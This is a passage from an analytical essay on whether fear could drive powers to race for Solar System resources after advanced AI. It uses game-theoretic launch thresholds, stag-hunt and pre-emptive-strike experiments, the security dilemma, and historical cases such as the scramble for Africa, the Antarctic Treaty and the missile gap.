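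Fear of attack also changes how outside intervention affects the risk of war. If everyone knows the payoffs exactly, a promise to stop a war after some delay makes war more likely, because the attacker keeps its early gains and avoids the painful years that would have followed. If each side has private doubts about the payoffs, the promise can make peace more secure, because it also rescues the victim and so makes each side less afraid of being attacked. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that it does so when the gap between the attacker and the victim would otherwise keep widening. The gap between two exponentially growing industries would keep widening in this way. A power that launched first would also make most of its gains late, whereas the attacker in their model gains early, so even a slow intervention could reduce both the power's temptation to launch and its rival's fear.

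*The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) finds that expecting an attack encourages each side to attack if conflict would do little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, a side that expects aggression tends to hold back. A race for unclaimed asteroids looks like the dangerous case, since nobody has to fight for the first claims. In an extension of the paper's model, taking territory today may raise the risk of conflict later, so a power that launched to feel safer might not end up safer.

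### Whether security seekers can recognise each other

The political scientist Andrew Kydd doubts that fear alone starts many conflicts. In his 1997 article *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing*, he argues that states seeking only security can show this through restraint that requires sacrifice, and so have little reason to fight each other. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that trustworthy actors can reassure each other if they will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy actors will. Laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* support the direction of the effects he predicted.

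The disagreement with Baliga and Sjöström comes partly from how each side describes the players. Kydd's 1997 model has only greedy states and security seekers. If greedy states are rare enough, no security seeker has a reason to arm, and the chain never starts. In the launch game, if every security seeker had a g of 3, each could tolerate a 50 percent chance of a launch, so a 14 percent share of expansionists would alarm none of them. Real governments surely vary in how much they value waiting, which favours Baliga and Sjöström's description. But if a power could convince others that it was far from the point of launching, the situation would be closer to Kydd's model.

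Such a signal has to hurt an expansionist more than it hurts a security seeker. In the original example, if two powers will race unless one wins the other's trust, a security seeker that wins trust raises its payoff from 4 to 10, a gain of 6. An expansionist can launch while its trusting rival waits, so if launching alone gives it 12, it gains 8. An expansionist by definition prefers launching alone to waiting together, so being trusted is always worth more to it than to a security seeker if the other payoffs are the same. It would therefore copy any gesture that hurts both kinds of power equally.

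A power's restraint is more convincing if it leaves that power less able to exploit the trust it gains. A power could scrap heavy rockets, or leave the best orbits near the Sun empty. It could also design its space factories to depend on parts from Earth, so that they couldn't copy themselves. An expansionist that took these steps would give up the head start it was planning on, while a security seeker would lose only some income and some insurance.

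Fast growth makes all of these signals easier for an expansionist power to imitate. A power that scrapped 99 percent of its launch industry would need fewer than seven doublings to rebuild it. That would take a little over four years if industry doubled every 0.63 years, but less than seven months if it doubled every month. An expansionist power might accept a seven-month delay to stop a rival from worrying.

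Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, identifies three further difficulties, all of which apply to space:

- A rising power may behave well only until it is strong enough to do otherwise, so its restraint today says little about what it will do later. A power that expects to have far better AI in two years has an obvious reason to be patient.
- The gestures that reassure a rival most often leave the sender exposed. Honest powers are therefore reluctant to make them, and an expansionist that makes none doesn't stand out.
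- A rival may not know which goal explains a concession. A power that gives up mining the Moon might love peace, or it might care only about the Sun.

Yoder also notes that the greediest states usually pursue their aims at once instead of trying to reassure others. Moderately greedy powers are therefore the most likely to fake restraint, and their behaviour is the hardest to distinguish from caution.

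When both powers wait, each therefore learns something about the other. In the example with the narrower range, suppose both powers could have launched this year and neither did. If both followed the calmer equilibrium, each must have a g above 0.63, so neither is an expansionist and the reason for fear is gone. But a quiet year is much weaker evidence if an expansionist would gain by waiting until it was stronger.

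*Costly Concealment* (2022) argues that states can reassure each other just by maintaining a cooperative public line, which others had dismissed as cheap talk, because a hostile state has to make its real plans in secret, and secrecy is burdensome. Planning a launch used to require thousands of people, any of whom might reveal the plan. A power that left the planning to AI systems could hide its intentions more easily, so its friendly statements would be weaker evidence of what it intended.

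Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote Kydd's conclusion that tragic spirals between security seekers should be "a small proportion of observed conflicts", especially as information improves. They reply that this need not hold when the same parties face each other repeatedly, because even rare misperceptions can then cause long conflicts.

### The dark forest

Liu Cixin's science fiction novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) depicts an extreme form of reciprocal fear. Civilisations hide from one another because any that reveals itself is likely to be destroyed by a stranger that can't be sure of its intentions. By this reasoning, a civilisation that finds another should strike immediately.

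Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, points out that this reasoning usually leaves out third parties. Of 16 earlier treatments of the choice, 10 assume a fixed and known set of players. In Dam's model, an agent has located one neighbour and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither, but can never be sure that it has found everyone nearby. Unseen agents may attack the agent, help it or strike the neighbour, and may do so in response to the agent's choice.

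This weakens the case for a first strike even against a neighbour known to be hostile. In Dam's example, the agent has a 90 percent chance of surviving each step in which nobody attacks it, and each attack by the neighbour is 99 percent likely to end it. Over three steps, if no unseen agent acts, striking gives an expected 2.63 steps of survival and holding back gives 1.91. Striking is the better choice whatever else the agent believes only if the agent puts the chance of an unseen agent acting at 44.5 percent or less. Above that, some possible beliefs favour another course, such as the belief that a hidden third party will protect those who hold back and attack those who strike. The limit falls to 39.8 percent over six later steps and to 3.9 percent over 200.

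These limits show only that some belief about unseen agents would make striking a mistake. That belief may be far-fetched, and a confident attacker could reply that it has no reason to expect a hidden protector. Dam's result refutes the claim that a first strike is right whatever else may be out there, but it does not show that restraint is right.

Most of what makes the dark forest frightening doesn't apply to powers that share a planet. They have traded with and spied on each other for decades, so each knows a good deal about how the other makes decisions. A launch also doesn't destroy the other side. A power that discovers its rival's factories among the asteroids still has its own industry and weapons, and can respond in days or months rather than the years that light takes to travel between stars. It can also talk to its rival. Dam cites earlier work by Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, who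 attribute the danger of first contact to a lack of communication, and in Baliga and Sjöström's model, communication lets many of the cautious countries avoid an arms race.

Third parties on Earth also matter, and the two-power launch game leaves them out. Smaller states and companies might side against whoever launches first, which would make an early launch less attractive. They might also launch machines of their own while the two leading powers watched each other. A secret project would be an unseen agent in Dam's sense, and each leading power could mistake the project's first machines in space for the other's.

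## How restraint and preparation are misread

A power that estimates a 30 percent chance that its rival will launch may be right, given what it knows. Suspicion of that kind reflects uncertainty, but governments also make mistakes, such as seeing preparation where there is none or missing a rival's restraint. In *Three Types of Spirals*, the MIT political scientist Stephen Van Evera argues that self-feeding conflicts need different solutions depending on their cause. In a security dilemma spiral, a state knows that the steps it takes for its own safety also threaten others, so it needs another way to be safe. A state that frightens others without knowing it first needs to learn that it is doing so.

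### Two models with opposite remedies

Suppose a power places warning satellites near the asteroids, and a month later its rival doubles its cargo flights there. The satellites may have frightened the rival, or the rival may be testing how much it can get away with. Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* describes a model for each reading, and the MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compares the two.

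In the spiral model, a state punishes another because it wrongly expects punishment to improve the other's behaviour. The punishment frightens or angers the other state, which becomes more aggressive. The first state decides it was too mild and punishes harder, although the remedy is conciliation, and a minor difference grows into a confrontation.

In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions because it wrongly expects them to satisfy its rival. The rival decides that its threats worked and demands more. When the first state finally stands firm, the rival doesn't believe it, goes too far and sets off a war. The remedy in this model is to refuse concessions from the start.

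A believer in the spiral model would therefore explain the warning satellites or pull them back, while a believer in the deterrence model would keep them and threaten to respond. Either policy makes things worse if the model behind it is wrong. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, argued that the two camps in the Cold War disagreed mainly about what the Soviet Union wanted, rather than about values or how international politics works. The evidence could seldom settle that disagreement. Jervis compared the problem to looking at a ball with one eye, because a golf ball close up and a basketball farther away can make the same image.

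The handout lists conditions that favour firmness. One is that the other state is an aggressor and knows it, since it will then see a concession as weakness. Another is that the resources are cumulative, so each gain makes the next one easier. Few resources are more cumulative than an asteroid that can be turned into factories. Even a rival with modest aims might want more once it could take more, so concessions in space are riskier than most concessions on Earth. But firmness would still alarm a rival that was acting only out of fear.

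Threats can also fail because the two sides value things differently, a problem Jervis discussed in *Deterrence and Perception*. If a power threatened to answer any launch with one of its own, a rival that expected to win the resulting race might not see that as much of a punishment.

### Why a power's own steps look harmless to it

Butterfield blamed leaders' failure to imagine how others see them. According to the handout, leaders also believe that the other side's behaviour forced them to take hostile steps, and they assume that the other side knows this. So when it reacts with hostility, they see unprovoked malice.

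Something similar happened in September 2026, when the US Space Force confirmed that it had put weapons into orbit for the first time and singled out China as a threat, according to The Straits Times' *China urges US to ‘stop preparing for war in outer space’* (2026). The next day, China, which has its own anti-satellite weapons, told the US to "stop preparing for war" in space.

Leaders also tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and better planned than it is, as Jervis hypothesised. Chinese military writing on space provides a detailed example. *Chinese Military Views of Low Earth Orbit* (Wang, Smith and Garafola, 2025), a RAND study for the US Space Force, surveyed about 120 journal articles and ten textbooks from the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA's researchers assumed that White House policy, Pentagon doctrine and SpaceX's launches of Starlink internet satellites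 were coordinated steps towards American military dominance in space. Some claimed that Starlink satellites could ram other satellites or shoot down missiles, citing their collision-avoidance software.

The researchers were right about some things. *China's Starlink Response* (Stephens, 2026) calls the fear of Starlink attacking Chinese satellites "pure panic", but adds that Starshield, the American military version, has some of the abilities that the PLA attributes to Starlink. The line between company and government is also not always clear. The Lowy Institute's *The cloud is moving into orbit* reports that SpaceX and three other American space companies withdrew from a French space summit in September 2026, and that French officials blamed pressure from the Trump administration. An analyst in Beijing who already believed that Washington directs SpaceX would have taken this as confirmation.

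Restraint is unlikely to change beliefs like these. PLA scholars have claimed that missions of the space shuttles Challenger and Discovery were cover for weapons tests. If the United States held back in space, analysts who thought this way could conclude that it was hiding something or wasn't ready. Wang and colleagues advise American planners not to accept higher costs, delays or lower readiness to calm Chinese fears, because they think reassurance is unlikely to work. They may be right, but a government that follows their advice also stops producing evidence that could show reassurance works.

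China is building its own large satellite constellation, which PLA writers discuss as a countermeasure to Starlink. Wang and colleagues conclude that it will be a military system. China's exaggerated fear of Starlink has thus helped produce a system that American planners have good reason to worry about.

### Machines with two uses

Most of the machines that a power would need to claim the Solar System also have ordinary uses.

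| Activity | Ordinary purpose | What a frightened rival could see |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid mining | Metals and water for use in space | Raw material for solar collectors, and a claim to the best asteroids |
| Lunar industry | Research bases, fuel and building material | Factories that no longer depend on rockets from Earth |
| Orbital solar power | Electricity for the ground or for spacecraft | The first collectors of a Dyson swarm |
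| Orbital computing | Data centres that need no land or cooling water | A reason to build collectors without limit, and computers to run them |

Orbital computing has advanced furthest. On 25 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved SpaceX's plan for up to a million data-centre satellites, called Starmind, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Eight other companies, four of them not American, have similar plans. A Chinese university says it already runs an orbital computing service with more than 100 users.

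SpaceX's application described the satellites as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) explains that such a civilisation can use all the energy of its star, so SpaceX was in effect telling its regulator that it was starting on a Dyson swarm.

The hardware is nowhere near the company's stated ambition. The satellites will be 70 to 75 metres in size, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). Even if each were a solid 75-metre square, a million of them would catch only about one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output. The satellites also can't build more of themselves. A foreign analyst has to decide whether to go by the hardware or the ambition, and the FCC's chairman made that choice harder by announcing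 that such constellations would "extend America's lead in Super Intelligence".

Even the pace of construction could mislead. The licence requires SpaceX to launch a tenth of the satellites by November 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The FCC sets deadlines like these to stop companies from holding unused radio frequencies that others want. SpaceX had asked for an exemption. If it only just met the deadlines, it would launch 400,000 satellites between 2035 and 2038, which outsiders could easily see as a rush to occupy the best orbits.

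### A swarm disguised as a mine

Jordan Stone, in the essay on three stages of competition, describes how a power could exploit this ambiguity. It would start as an asteroid-mining business and build solar collectors only millimetres thick, which would be almost invisible to telescopes on Earth when turned edge-on. The miners could also work on asteroids on the far side of the Sun. If anybody noticed the collectors, the company could say they powered the mine, which would be true for some years.

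Stone was only about 20 percent sure that anyone could do this, and did not expect a successful attempt to stay secret for long. The commenter who compared today's space research to a medieval blacksmith's work was more doubtful, because catching up quickly would take a joint effort larger than the Apollo programme, and such an effort is "the opposite of discreet". Advanced AI weakens this objection because fewer people would know the secret, but the programme would still need rockets and test flights.

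Hiding would also slow the swarm's growth. A flat collector makes full power only when it faces the Sun. One that circled close to the Sun with its edge always towards Earth would lose a little over a third of its power on average, and a telescope away from Earth could still see it.

Stone's 20 percent is the chance that a hidden swarm is possible at all, so the chance that a particular rival is building one now must be lower. In the original launch game, the threshold for launching was 40 percent, so a power that had seen nothing suspicious should not launch because of this fear alone. But the threshold fell to 14 percent when launching alone was almost as good as waiting together. A power in that position that mistook the 20 percent for the chance that its rival was building a swarm would launch even if the rival were an honest mining company.

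### False alarms

Suppose two security seekers both adopt a sensible-looking rule, which is to wait unless the other seems to have launched. Each has a 1 percent chance per year of a mistaken alarm. One mistake is enough to start a race, because the power that acts on it really does launch, and the other then has a real launch to respond to. The chance of at least one false alarm in 50 years is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

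The exponent is 100 because there are two powers and 50 years. Assuming mistakes are independent, the table shows how the danger changes with the length of the wait, the number of powers and the error rate.

| | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two powers, 1% a year each | 6% | 18% | 63% |
| Ten powers, 1% a year each | 26% | 63% | 99% |
| Two powers, 0.1% a year each | 0.6% | 2% | 10% |

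Two powers could risk a short reflection with fairly ordinary warning systems, while a reflection lasting centuries would need almost perfect ones.

How a power should respond to an alarm depends on what it believed beforehand. Let r be the chance that the rival really launches in a given year, and q the chance of a false alarm in a year without a launch. If the warning system never misses a real launch, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

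r / (r + (1 − r)q).

With q at 1 percent, an official who thinks the rival has a 1 percent chance of launching each year should give the alarm a 50 percent chance of being genuine. A colleague who puts the rival's chance at 0.1 percent should say 9 percent. If the threshold for launching is 40 percent, the first official would launch and the second would wait. They use the same data and formula but disagree because they started with different beliefs about the rival, which is the reason Jervis gave for the Cold War dispute.

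Each power's use of the rule can also justify the other's. Suppose neither power would launch first on purpose, and both know this. Each still has a 1 percent chance per year of launching by mistake, so r is 1 percent and an alarm is about 50 percent likely to be genuine. That is above the threshold, so each power is right to act on its alarms as long as the other does the same. If both cut their error rates to 0.1 percent, alarms would become ten times rarer, but each would still be about 50 percent likely to be genuine.

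The loop breaks if one power becomes slower to act. If it checks its alarms and dismisses nine out of ten false ones, its chance of launching by mistake falls to 0.1 percent a year. An alarm about that power is then only 9 percent likely to be genuine, so its rival can reasonably wait and check again.

A power that launched because of a false alarm might never learn of its error. Its rival would respond by launching too, and a few months later the rival would have factories among the asteroids, which would make the alarm seem correct.

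### Mistakes about the prize

A power can judge its rival correctly and still launch needlessly because it is wrong about the payoffs. Suppose industry in space grows slowly enough for a latecomer to get a decent share, but one power's engineers think whoever starts first takes everything.

| | W: both wait | T: launch alone | P: both launch | S: wait while the rival launches | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
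| True payoffs | 10 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0.67 |
| What the power believes | 10 | 9.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.11 |

If there is a 20 percent chance that a rival will launch, the power expects 8.4 from launching and 8.0 from waiting, so it launches. But waiting is actually worth 8.6 and launching 7.2.

A power that knows the true payoffs may still launch first if it thinks its rival holds the mistaken belief, because it will then expect the rival to launch at the slightest alarm. Correcting one side's engineers is therefore not enough unless the other side knows they have been corrected.

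The current gap between American and Chinese launches could easily encourage this mistake. SpaceX launched 3,169 satellites in 2025 and China launched 371, according to Stephens. Wang and colleagues found that a sense of being behind was the most common influence on Chinese fears of Starlink. In June 2026, the PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, devoted a full page to the danger of an arms race in low orbit. One article blamed America's "first-mover technological advantages", as reported by Zhang (2026) in *China’s military mouthpiece cites SpaceX role in warning of satellite arms race*.

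The lead in rockets is real, but others can catch up. Two Chinese organisations recovered reusable boosters for the first time that summer, although an industry analyst told Stephens that the effect on launch capacity would be small at first. A lead in self-copying factories might be much harder to overcome, but today's launch figures are no evidence of that.

Accurate information won't always calm governments. Van Evera, in *What Were They Thinking?*, notes that states sometimes stay at peace because they don't realise how insecure they are, although he thinks misperception more often raises the risk of war. If industry in space could double every month, a government that expected each doubling to take years might be content to wait, and an accurate briefing could start a race to claim resources.

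### Would AI advisers make fewer mistakes?

Post-AGI powers would presumably ask their AI systems what a rival was doing. Optimistically, these systems could avoid some well-known human habits. Jervis observed that Churchill and Chamberlain each fitted every Nazi move into what he already believed about Hitler. Churchill was right, but not because he was more open-minded. An AI system could work through the spiral and deterrence readings separately and report which facts would distinguish them. Its owners could also swap the countries' names in the file and see whether its verdict changed.

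An adviser could also check where claims come from. Wang and colleagues found several Chinese publications citing a 2020 PLA simulation in which Starlink intercepted all 350 ballistic missiles. Little information is available about the simulation's assumptions, and Starlink has no known ability to intercept missiles. An adviser that traced the claim to its source could have warned readers not to rely on it.

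But advisers learn from what people have written. An AI system that drew its briefing from the literature in the RAND survey would find near-universal agreement that the United States seeks to dominate space, and could easily mistake a widely repeated claim for a confirmed one. Institutions might not welcome a correction either. Wang and colleagues suggest that some Chinese researchers, most likely at contractors, may have an incentive to exaggerate Starlink because a bigger threat brings in more money, and these same researchers could end up choosing the adviser's sources.

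The benefit of having several advisers depends on how independent their mistakes are. Suppose each adviser has a 1 percent chance per year of raising a false alarm, and a power launches only if at least two of its three advisers agree. If their mistakes are independent, the power's false-alarm rate falls to about 0.03 percent a year. The risk that at least one of two such powers launches on a false alarm within 50 years falls from 63 percent, with one adviser each, to about 3 percent. If each power's three advisers were copies of one model that always made the same mistakes, the risk would stay at 63 percent.

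If both powers relied on the same model and its errors always led them to launch in the same year, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in 50 years would fall to 39 percent, because there would be fewer separate occasions for error. But the chance that both launch by mistake in the same year during that period would rise from 0.5 percent to 39 percent. Shared errors are therefore less dangerous than independent ones when one launch is enough to cause a race, but much more dangerous if a calm rival could have talked the mistaken power into stopping.

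An AI system that monitors everything constantly also has far more chances to be wrong. Suppose it checks each of a million satellites once a day for signs of a launch, and wrongly flags one in a billion checks. If the errors are independent, it has a 31 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm in any given year. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would require an error rate of about one in 36 billion checks. People could investigate an alarm every few years without much trouble, as long as they had not also given the system authority to respond.

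## What experiments and past races show

The calculations so far show what a power should do if it weighs its fears correctly. In laboratory games with similar payoffs, many people strike a partner who has nothing to gain by striking them. Governments have seldom started wars out of this kind of fear, but fear has led them to claim land and build missiles. A launch to claim space resources is more like those steps than like starting a war.

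### Waiting together in the laboratory

The best-known test of a stag hunt with many players is *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). According to *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991), students in Texas played in groups of 14 to 16, and each student chose an effort level from 1 to 7 in each of several rounds, without talking. Higher effort cost more, and the lowest effort in the group limited what everyone earned. Each student earned $1.30 a round if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

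If 7 and 1 had been the only choices, g and L would both have been 60 cents, so the threshold for two players would have been 50 percent. For a group of 15, the formula for many powers shows that choosing 7 makes sense only if each of the others is less than 5 percent likely to choose 1. Within ten rounds, 72 percent of the students had dropped to the lowest effort.

For some groups, the experimenters then made effort free, so students risked nothing by trusting one another, and by the fifth round 96 percent chose the highest effort. When the experimenters restored the cost, trust became risky again, and within five rounds 84 percent were choosing the lowest effort despite their earlier cooperation.

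Pairs did far better when the same two students played together every round, and 90 percent reached the highest effort within seven rounds. Effort showed no clear trend when partners changed each round, so it probably helped that a student could teach one partner what to expect. Two leading powers that watch each other for years resemble the fixed pairs, but they may not be able to correct a mistake as easily as a student, who could choose 1 in one round and 7 in the next.

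Large groups can cooperate better if they start small. Lecture slides from UC San Diego summarise a 2006 experiment by Roberto Weber, who began with two players and added others until there were twelve. Growing a group slowly helped, but only if newcomers knew how the earlier rounds had gone. An agreement to wait might likewise spread from two powers to many, as long as latecomers could see its record.

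The launch threshold predicts behaviour fairly well. In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) gathered data on 970 people from eight earlier stag hunt experiments and found that cooperation rose with the threshold. They then had 70 students play 16 versions of the game in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. The table shows four of those versions.

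| Launch threshold | Share cooperating in round 1 | Share cooperating in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | 40% | 9% |
| 38.5% | 47% | 20% |
| 56.5% | 63% | 57% |
| 76.5% | 84% | 97% |

The original launch game, with its 40 percent threshold, resembles the version in the second row, where cooperation fell by more than half. But when students played only that version, cooperation started higher and grew with experience.

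Early luck also seems to matter a great deal. In the version with a threshold of 56.5 percent, cooperation rose above 90 percent in one session and fell below 20 percent in another. Powers with the same technology and preferences could therefore end up waiting or racing depending on how their first few encounters went.

### Striking first out of fear

In these games a player can fail to cooperate with a partner but cannot disarm them. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) describes a game that allows disarming. Two players each receive 1,500 yen and can press a button at any time within one minute. If neither presses, both keep all their money. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, and the other player loses 1,000 yen and can no longer press. A player who cared only about money would press only out of fear that the other was about to.

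When both players had a button to attack with, almost half attacked. When only one player had a button, and so had nothing to fear, just 1 of 26 did. If two attackers are equally likely to be first, attacking loses 100 yen (g) when the other player would have held back and saves an average of 450 yen (L) when the other would have attacked. A player therefore does better by attacking if the chance that the other will attack is above 18 percent. The actual share was almost half, so those who attacked out of fear were right to be afraid, although nobody had a reason to attack a player who would have held back.

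Other versions of the game gave mixed results. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes one with 176 students in which an attack did less damage. This raised the threshold, meaning the chance of being attacked above which striking first pays, to 33 percent. Only 19 percent attacked, so the attackers would have earned more by trusting their partners. But in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016), the threshold was 40 percent and about 40 percent of individuals still attacked.

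Mifune and colleagues also let teams of three discuss the decision for five minutes. Teams facing other teams attacked about as often as individuals facing individuals, so discussion did not obviously reduce attacks. Teams facing a single person attacked about twice as often, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that a team may have felt more exposed, because it had three times as much money to lose, or may have wrongly assumed that a lone opponent would panic. A strong power could also wrongly assume that a weak one would panic.

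Fear may not explain every attack. Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, ran the game with 140 Chinese students. When both players had a button, 57 percent attacked, but so did 32 percent of those whose partner had no button. That rate, far higher than 1 in 26, suggests that spite or confusion led to some attacks in the ordinary game too.

The students then got a second button. Pressing it cost both players a little and prevented any further attack. When both players could strike, only 13 percent attacked and 46 percent chose protection. Kashihara and Shimizu (2024) found similar results among 1,153 people in Japan, in a version without time pressure where a player could pay to block an attack. About 13 percent attacked and between 42 and 48 percent defended.

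Many frightened people will therefore protect themselves without hurting anyone if they can. A power worried about space might do the same if it could secure its future share without appearing to make a claim. There are few ways to do this, because most machines that could secure a power's share could also be used to seize another power's.

Players' beliefs about a rival country also matter. In *War or Peace?*, Jing, Gries and colleagues (2017) had American, Chinese and Japanese students play the game against one another. The Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and the Americans more often than they attacked their compatriots, and students who saw relations between two countries as more competitive attacked more. In a second study, 127 American adults first watched real CNN interviews about economic ties with China. A positive portrayal led to fewer attacks on Chinese players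 than a negative one.

Ordinary people made these attacks. *Conjecturing Harmful Intent and Preemptive Strike in Paranoia* found that players who struck first assumed that their opponents meant harm, but that a tendency to paranoia had only a weak and statistically insignificant effect on whether players struck. Still, the students had seconds to act, no advisers and only pocket money at stake. A government considering a launch would have months to decide and much more to lose.

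### When the players can arm

Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, studied the dilemma in a game with many rounds. In any round a player could knock out the other, who then lost all earnings so far, earned much less afterwards and could not strike back. They compared four versions of the game and found no pure nastiness among players but a strong fear of it. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, report that fear led up to 80 percent of players to strike, although mutual trust could greatly reduce the hostility.

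Abbink and colleagues then added an arms race. In fixed pairs, 228 students in Australia played 12 rounds, and each could buy one "rocket" a round for a dollar. A player with more rockets could knock out the other for $1.50. If both had the same number, a strike knocked out both. Neither rockets nor strikes earned any money.

| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Equal start, rockets visible | 13 of 29 (45%) |
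| Equal start, rockets hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, and the two can trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

In the model Chassang and Padro i Miquel use, a large imbalance of power makes peace easier to keep, whereas in this experiment a small imbalance made it harder. The two results are compatible, because 15 of the 21 strikes in the third version came when the players were only half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs ended up at least one and a half rockets apart. A player with a tiny lead could lose it in the next round. A power with a few months' lead in space would be in a similar position, and would have more reason to use its lead at once than a power years ahead.

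Hiding the rockets made strikes rare because a player who attacked a stronger opponent would only eliminate itself. Players still spent about as much on rockets as before. The result is weak evidence for secrecy in space, where a power can launch without being stronger than its rival.

With trade, each pair had seven dollars to divide in every round until one player struck. The players nearly always agreed on a division, and in the peaceful pairs about nine in ten divisions were equal. Powers that rely on each other for chips or materials would also have something to lose by launching. That restraint would weaken as a power's factories in space became able to supply themselves.

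### How rarely states strike first

States seem to strike out of fear much less often than students do. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states since 1816. He counted a war as pre-emptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. Only three qualified: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

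One of Reiter's explanations is that striking first damages a state politically. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's leaders knew that an Arab attack was coming and decided not to strike first, largely because they feared losing American support. A launch would do less political damage, because it need not kill anybody or cross a border, and a government could describe it as a mining programme.

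The definition also leaves out preventive wars, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker in a few years. Even the First World War is a disputed case, because many historians think German leaders worried less about an immediate attack than about how strong Russia would be by 1917. And a count of wars excludes what frightened states do short of war, such as arming, mobilising or seizing undefended territory.

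A launch out of fear would often resemble a preventive war, since the fear is of what a rival's industry would become. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, studied this in a bargaining game where one side grows stronger between two rounds and the other can fight before that happens. Players fought less when the shift in power was small, when the rising side could commit to a later offer, and when the two could talk. Industry that doubled every few months would produce a very large shift, and a power would find it hard to commit to not using the strength it gained.

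### Claiming land before a rival does

In 1870 European states controlled about a tenth of Africa. By 1914 they controlled almost all of it except Ethiopia and Liberia. Their governments raced to claim territory they expected a rival to take if they didn't. They treated the continent as unclaimed, although it was full of people, many of whom died resisting conquest.

Britain took some land mainly to keep a rival out. In 1885 it declared a protectorate over Bechuanaland, now Botswana, largely to stop Germany's new colony on the Atlantic coast from linking up with the Boer republics. A year earlier in Cameroon, a German envoy had signed treaties with local rulers a few days before a British consul arrived to do the same. In 1893 Lord Rosebery, then foreign secretary, used a mining expression when he said that Britain was "pegging out claims for the future".

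Fear's role in the scramble for Africa as a whole is less certain. Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher argued in *Africa and the Victorians* (1961) that British ministers took much of East Africa to protect the Suez Canal and the route to India, not because they expected the land to be profitable. Other historians give more weight to trade, finance and domestic politics. Leopold II of Belgium wanted the Congo for profit. These motives probably reinforced each other, as in the model where a few aggressors alarm the slightly more cautious, who then alarm the rest.

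At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the powers tried to bring some order to the race for territory. The General Act required any power that took new land on the African coast to notify the others and to establish enough authority there to protect existing rights. This rule of "effective occupation" was weak as written, because it did not cover the interior and it exempted protectorates from the duty to establish authority.

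Governments soon used the principle against each other inland anyway. In 1890 Britain forced Portugal to abandon its claim to the land between Angola and Mozambique, partly on the grounds that Portugal did not occupy it. Powers could no longer safely rely on claims drawn on a map, so they had more reason to send soldiers and officials. A rule that awarded an asteroid to whoever worked it first would also encourage powers to hurry, and machines could occupy asteroids much faster than officials could occupy Africa.

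Antarctica also attracted pre-emptive claims, but they had the opposite result. Norway annexed Queen Maud Land in January 1939, days before a German expedition reached it. By the 1950s seven countries had claims, and those of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party trying to land at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but reserved the right to make them.

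Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 without deciding who owned what. Article IV lets each country keep its existing legal position, forbids new or larger claims while the treaty is in force, and provides that nothing a country does there in the meantime can strengthen its claim. Countries therefore have much less reason to build an outpost before somebody else does than they had under the Berlin principle, when a new outpost helped to secure the land around it.

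This bargain was easy to accept because the land had little value. Nobody had found minerals there worth the cost of extracting them, so a country that kept its word while another cheated would have lost little (a small L in the launch game). In a protocol signed in 1991, the treaty parties banned mining, again before any had begun.

Inspection also helped. The treaty bans military bases and weapons tests, and it lets observers from the main parties enter any station at any time. Because there were few stations and no industry that could hide a military project, a visit could settle most doubts.

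Space offers the same chance to agree before anyone can profit, but the Antarctic freeze on claims would be harder to copy there, because solar collectors near the Sun would make their owner stronger whatever the law said about title, whereas an Antarctic base adds almost nothing to a country's power at home. L would also be large for everyone who had stayed away.

### Racing against missiles that did not exist

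After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, many Americans became convinced that the Soviets would soon pull far ahead in long-range missiles. Some officials forecast that they would have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960.

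The missile gap favoured the United States. In September 1961, using photographs from spy satellites, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. The Kennedy administration still expanded its missile forces. By 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 land-based intercontinental missiles and 41 missile submarines.

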